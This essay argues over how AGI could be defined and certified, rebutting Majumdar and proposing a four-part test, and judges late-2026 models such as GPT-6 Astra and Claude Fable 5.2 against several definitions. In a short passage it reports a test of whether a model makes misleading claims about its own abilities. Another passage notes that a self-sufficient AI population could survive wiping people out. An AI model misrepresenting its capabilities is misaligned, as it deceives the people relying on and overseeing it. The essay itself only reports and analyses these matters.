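Majumdar rejects using the minimum score because adding one task designed to defeat the system would lower it. This is a serious problem for an open-ended set of tasks, but the four-part test uses a list of fields, fixed before the test begins, in which human experts do good work. A field that also defeats the experts would have a low baseline.

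One of his own results supports using the minimum. If a critic may choose any weights for a finite list of tasks, the lowest weighted mean they can produce equals the minimum score, which they get by putting all the weight on the weakest task. For system A, that task is nursing, and the mean is 0.3. A system that passes by the minimum therefore passes under any weights, so people don't have to agree on whether nursing matters more than tax law.

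Majumdar also claims that if a system fails at even one task, an arbitrarily small shift in the weights can stop it from counting as an AGI, but his proof doesn't support this. The proof moves weight onto a failing task, and the amount moved has to exceed the tolerated share of failures. A very small shift is enough only if the system is already close to the limit. If the tester tolerates 5% and the system's failures currently carry 1% of the weight, a shift of less than four percentage points can't make it fail.

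The weights given to different kinds of task still matter within a field. Suppose the system gets 98% of simple tax returns right and 83% of complex ones, while accountants get 93% and 88%. If one return in five is complex, the system gets 95% right overall and the accountants 92%. They tie when half the returns are complex, and the accountants do better when more than half are. The tester should therefore publish separate scores for the main kinds of task, so that a client with an unusual mix can recalculate the result.

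### Can an algorithm certify an AGI?

Majumdar concludes that no algorithm can reliably decide whether a system is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about questions of what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints a certain word. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. Majumdar argues that the theorem applies because whether a system is an AGI depends on what it does, and some systems would qualify while others wouldn't. It would follow that an AI can't certify itself or an improved successor as an AGI either.

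The theorem depends on programs that may run forever. A program that has run for a year without printing the word might still print it tomorrow, so running it that long doesn't settle the question. A deadline removes this difficulty, because an algorithm can determine whether a program prints the word within a million steps by running it for a million steps and checking the output.

The four-part test has deadlines of this kind, because every task has a budget. If the list of tasks is finite, an algorithm can run the system on each one, stop it when the budget runs out, score the result and compare it with the expert baseline. This always ends with an answer. Majumdar assumes that a computer can simulate a system's work on a task within its budget. For a finite list of tasks that a computer can also score, that assumption is enough to build the certifier he says can't exist.

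Random choices don't change this in principle, because only finitely many of them fit within a budget and the algorithm could try every combination. In practice, a tester would run each task several times and accept a margin of error. Some work, such as nursing, is too hard to simulate, but people can watch the system do it and judge the results.

The argument still partly applies to an infinite list. No finite number of successes could confirm that a system succeeds at every task on the list, though a single failure would refute it.

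Majumdar also limits the certifier to the same kind of budget as the system, and he has a point. A test with 100 three-hour tasks in each of 60 fields takes 18,000 hours, so a system with a three-hour budget couldn't run it on itself or a successor. But examiners need more time than candidates, and an AI with a large enough budget could run the test. The real obstacles to certifying an AGI are the cost of testing, sampling error and the difficulty of judging the work.

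### What a checkable claim has to state

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that vague goals lead to claims nobody can refute. They also point out that researchers who don't say in advance what they are testing can easily present whatever they find as what they were looking for. Zhu avoided this by predicting before the analysis that removing the effect of release dates would lower the common factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9, and he reported that the prediction had failed.

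A claim that a system is an AGI should be just as easy to disprove. In the table's example, an imaginary system passed in all 60 fields drawn from a list of 200. The most its developer could claim, at 95% confidence, is that the system would pass in at least 192 of the 200. Claiming all 200 would require testing the system in the other 140.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The system | the model version and harness, both frozen before the draw |
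| The fields | all 200, with their boundaries, the people who chose them and the method of drawing 60 |
| The tasks | 100 per field, weighted like the real caseload, with the scoring rules |
| The expert baseline | the median of 30 practising professionals per field, with their usual tools |
| The budget | an expert's normal fee and hours, with limits on data, tools and human help, and the cost both with and without training |
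| The learning | which fields were new to the system, its scores before and after study, and what it still remembered in later sessions |
| The rule for passing | every field must pass, within a stated margin, with at most one retest |
| The results | the score and margin of error in all 60 fields, including any first-round failures |
| The conclusion | at least 192 of the 200 fields, at 95% confidence |
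| What would refute it | nine or more failures when somebody tests the whole list |

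## Judging present systems

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Under the four-part definition, neither Astra nor any other public model of late 2026 is an AGI. These models are software and can't fix a pipe, so they fail on any list of fields that includes plumbing. It is much harder to say whether they would pass on a list of desk jobs, and most published results don't compare them with experts in those jobs.

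### The September claims

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Elsewhere he was vaguer. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then, when asked whether this is a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, summarises a pre-launch interview in which Brockman said the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. It is hard to see what evidence could refute such a loose claim.

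Huang gave even less evidence that can be checked. In a post quoted by 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, he says that getting from ChatGPT through o1 to Astra took only four years and that AGI has arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such announcement of the year. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more are on the way. Huang's commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though he could still be right.

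The fairest standard for OpenAI is the one in its own charter: systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presents this standard alongside the claim. OpenAI's GDPval tests something close to it, but the launch tables contain no GDPval score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work is missing.

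### The AGI Society's assessment

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, published an assessment of both claims. The society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also found no generally accepted test of AGI, so it collected the tests that researchers have proposed and looked for Astra's results on each.

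The collection begins with Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes by conversing like a person. It also includes Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test (making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen) and the robot student test (enrolling at a university and earning a degree). Astra had direct results on ARC-AGI-3 and various computer-based benchmarks, but nobody had tested it directly on several other abilities that researchers have proposed. For the imitation game, and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

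Evidence from an older model is good enough for conversation, because Astra is unlikely to be worse at it. The missing results matter more for the coffee and employment tests, because no earlier GPT model could make coffee or hold a job.

The Society also lists scores that OpenAI reported on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The table adds that page's scores for OpenAI's previous model and the best Claude model.

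| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating ordinary computer programs | 65.7% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | scientific research on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | professional work with many steps | 53.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
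| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | very hard academic questions | – | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of many tests | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

吴 takes these scores to show that Astra matches or beats people when the rules are clear and the answers are checkable, but still fails often when the work is long and the goal is vague. That seems roughly right, but the percentages alone can't show it, because a low score may just mean a hard test. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would beat experienced office workers if they completed 35% of it, but would be far below them if they completed 90%. The launch tables give no human expert scores for any of these tests, so we have S(d, B) but not E(d).

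The last row counts against the view that Astra crossed a line that earlier models hadn't. On that index, Astra scored only 0.3 points more than its predecessor and less than three Claude models that were already on sale. Its big gains were in particular kinds of work, such as office workflows and scientific research. So if a high general score made Astra an AGI, several other models had already qualified before Brockman made his claim.

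### The models of November

Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a newer version of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points higher than GPT-6 Astra and slightly higher than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which has 60 points.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If GPT-6 Astra's September score of 59.3% still stands, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 about 59%. So the best public models still fail, or only partly finish, around a third of this test's professional tasks.

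### Better than experts

It is easier to check whether a system does better than experts in mathematics, because the experts' best results are on record. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra then helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps between primes, which had stood for more than 80 years.

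Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes similar results in other fields. Before their release, the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. In 30 hours, they also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

Astra helped to get a result about prime numbers that specialists had sought for years. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. That may well be true of his own work, but it is hard to defend for the prime number result.

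Outside research, the evidence for beating experts is patchier. AI has beaten generalist doctors at diagnosing simulated cases and roughly tied with professional forecasters. Neither result came from testing Astra or Fable alone, and both are from fields where the answer eventually becomes clear. Axios reports that Astra can fill in a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which American employers report wages, but this is one of the easier tasks in tax work. To judge whether Astra passes in tax law, a tester would need a representative sample of a hundred returns that accountants handle, including some that involve divorces and foreign pensions.

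### Any field

The case against present systems is clearest in physical work. The definition allows tools, so a tester could connect a model to a robot and count the pair as one system. The closest evidence comes from a robotics test that measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on it and Fable 5.2 scored 75. But the test is an early version, and its makers are already adding harder tasks. It also compares models with each other, so we can't infer from a score of 79 how the model would compare with a plumber.

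One could also have the model instruct a person holding the wrench. That person's wages and any skill they contribute then count towards the budget. For example, a model that needs a plumber as its helper hasn't replaced a plumber.

Driving is a physical field with a proper human baseline, since the AGI Society lists Waymo's comparisons of its driverless cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. But Waymo's driver is a separate system that can't do work in other fields, such as preparing tax returns.

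How much it matters that a test leaves out physical work depends on the test's purpose. An insurer deciding whether AI could take over claims handling can learn something useful without testing plumbing, but should describe the result as a judgment about desk work only.

### Long projects

Todd listed the main weaknesses of AI models in early 2026. He thought they were worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to redo a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, fell for scams, and were bad at judging how confident to be. They were also weaker than experts at novel research.

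Some of this is out of date. The point about research no longer holds, at least in mathematics, given the proofs. Astra completes most of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. On OpenAI's internal test of whether a model makes misleading claims about its own abilities, Astra failed 4.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Performance on long projects has improved too, but less evenly. The best models can now complete software tasks that take a person about a week, with a 50% success rate. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, gives an earlier estimate for Astra in which raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the length of task it could handle from 12 hours to 70 minutes. If the same ratio holds, a model that succeeds 50% of the time on 40-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of up to about four hours.

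The essay also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without much thought, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. One shop is weak evidence, because plenty of new shops with human managers lose money. Still, a competent manager would have noticed that the rent was due, and these mistakes are the same kind as those on Todd's list. The AI was intelligent enough in the narrow sense, but it had to keep track of many dull obligations for months with nobody checking its work.

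### Learning that lasts

Astra learns unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, so it meets part of the learning condition for small tasks within one session. It is less clear whether Astra keeps what it learns.

Astra's release came with a new way of keeping notes in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Older models summarised their work whenever the context filled up, and each summary could lose details, such as why an earlier fix had failed. Astra can instead keep adding to its notes and search everything it saw earlier, including things it didn't write down. This should help a lot with a single long project, but an apprentice bookbinder needs the notes from the first book to help with the fiftieth. 虎嗅网 points out that Astra discarded the shorthand it invented for each game after that game ended, so it didn't build up a skill from one task to the next.

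Good notes may not be enough, either. According to 卜, Brockman said that OpenAI had spent months writing instructions to teach its models how to do things properly inside the company, and that these made Astra's work worse because it generalised better without them. This reflects well on Astra, but it also shows that written guidance can make a model perform worse, so a tester can't assume that a system with extensive notes has learned the job. The tester would have to compare its work with and without the notes.

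A fair summary is that present systems learn quickly and retain what they learn through workarounds of unknown quality.

### Within the budget

The models are now improving faster on cost than on the definition's other conditions. In November, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched it on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15% of the cost per task.

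Prices also differ greatly between models of similar ability. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. This comparison doesn't show whether either model is within the budget, which depends on what an expert would charge.

### Why results from several systems don't add up

OpenAI announced a proof that, under certain conditions, a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Whether this can happen is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the proof was the season's most impressive mathematical result, ahead of Astra's. 张 reports in *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman：AI已能生成新知识，智能体采用曲线“垂直上升”* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, sees the proof as a sign that AI can now generate new knowledge.

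He is right about AI in general, but a stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra only formalized and verified it. Because the announcement came within days of the AGI claims, readers could easily count it in Astra's favour by mistake. The proof doesn't show that the internal model is an AGI either, since that would also take evidence of its ability in fields such as nursing and tax law.

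The definition requires one system that passes in every field. Even many news stories about AI successes can at best show that some system passes in each field, which is a much weaker claim. Suppose three systems each pass in 40 of 60 fields, and no two fail in the same field. Two of the three then pass in every field, but none meets the definition, because each fails in 20 fields.

A single model can be several systems in practice. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards customers get. At launch, the public version refused such work, so it would have failed in any field that required it. Fable 5.2's score on Agents' Last Exam leaves out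 nine tasks on which a fallback model took over.

A company could still package several models as one product that could pass. But somebody has to build and test that product first, because choosing a model for each job is itself a skill.

### The case that human-level AI is already here

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. They think people demand too much of a general intelligence, which doesn't have to be perfect, know everything, resemble a human mind or outdo every human, because no person meets all of those standards. They also think that what a machine says and does should count as evidence of general intelligence, as it does for people.

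This is a strong argument about the word "intelligence". Someone who is completely paralysed can't do plumbing either, and nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. The models have also improved a lot since February. But Chen and colleagues explicitly leave superhuman ability out of their definition, so their conclusion is compatible with the models clearly failing the four-part test.

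Blaise Agüera y Arcas reaches the same conclusion by a different route. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains much broader abilities, because predicting the next word of a text takes a lot of knowledge about the world. Musser notes that this isn't true of people, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't separate in a language model. That may be so, but it only makes the system broad, and the AI shopkeeper was presumably fluent too.

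The forecaster Ajeya Cotra made her objection a few weeks before the Nature article, in reply to the policy writer Dean Ball, who had said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that Opus 4.5 couldn't do various useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought AI agents already surpassed experts on one-off tasks but lagged on open-ended projects, because they were poor at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. Her complaints about this 2025 model are still the best-supported complaints about the models of late 2026.

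Cotra doesn't find the argument over the word "AGI" very interesting, and proposes another milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, with the robots, power stations and chip factories they need, that could keep running and copying itself if every human died. She thinks one might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

The milestone of a self-sufficient AI population is much easier to picture than "virtually all cognitive tasks", and it is directly relevant to whether AI could survive wiping people out. But it measures something different from the four-part test. A system could pass the test in every field on the list while people still ran all the power stations, and a self-sufficient AI population wouldn't need to be good at nursing.

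### Marcus, Brundage and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks from a bet he made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

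1. Follow a new film, twists and jokes included, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its characters and their motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
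6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage treat success at eight or more of the tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The evidence is good for the tenth task, since Fable 5.2 formalized one of the most famous long proofs in mathematics. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are decent evidence for the fourth, although its games are much simpler than commercial games. The Navier–Stokes proof is a serious candidate for the ninth, if mathematics counts, but no public model found it.

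Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The scoring supports this objection. Three of the ten tasks call for prize-winning work, so a system that did all the others would have seven, and would need a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel to get to eight. The four-part definition with a median baseline is less demanding here, since it only requires novels as good as a typical professional novelist's. It is more demanding in another way, because it isn't limited to work that can be done at a desk, whereas all ten tasks can. Forrester also complains that Marcus switched to the ten-task definition after helping to write a milder one, in *A Definition of AGI*.

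### One body of evidence, many verdicts

The definitions disagree about present systems mostly because they ask for different things.

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on the best public models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | generality at any level of skill | AGI since the first large language models |
| Chen and colleagues | the flexible competence of an ordinary person | AGI since early 2026 at the latest |
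| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | plausible, but not shown |
| *A Definition of AGI* | full marks on ten mental abilities | unknown; GPT-5 had 57% in 2025 |
| OpenAI's charter | better than humans at most economically valuable work | probably not |
| ARC Prize | any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently as a human | not established |
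| Marcus and Brundage | eight of the ten tasks | a few tasks met, not eight |
| The four-part definition | every field, at the expert baseline, within the budget | no |

The verdict under the charter is the most debatable. Todd takes the charter to mean that employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and in early 2026 he thought this was clearly not the case. The labour-market evidence is only slightly more ambiguous now. 虎嗅网 cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff, but also a finding that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected. Employers can be slow to adopt something that works, so these figures lag behind what the models can do. But if AI outperformed people at most paid work, it would be strange for its heaviest users to keep hiring.

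Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived doesn't prove that it hasn't, though the same essay argues that a real arrival would end the dispute. People who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing whatever the machines do, and Agüera y Arcas and Marcus would probably disagree even about a system that passed the four-part test. The arrival may also never be obvious. 吴 cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point afterwards.

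### What used to depend on the verdict

Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, but for several years its licence covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. A declaration could therefore have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial threshold, under which AGI meant systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. This threshold is measurable, but it has little to do with generality, because a company could earn that much from one very good advertising system.

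In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, a decision previously left to OpenAI's board. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would keep some of its rights to OpenAI's research until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 regardless of the panel's decision, and would include models developed after AGI.

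The current terms, from April 2026, no longer include the AGI trigger. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how far the technology has advanced. 虎嗅网 also reports that a fixed term replaced the AGI clause. Amazon's cloud service now sells Astra, as does Microsoft's.

This helps explain why OpenAI could make its claim so casually. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel, which would have had to define AGI before deciding whether Astra qualified. By September 2026, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without anyone having to verify the claim.
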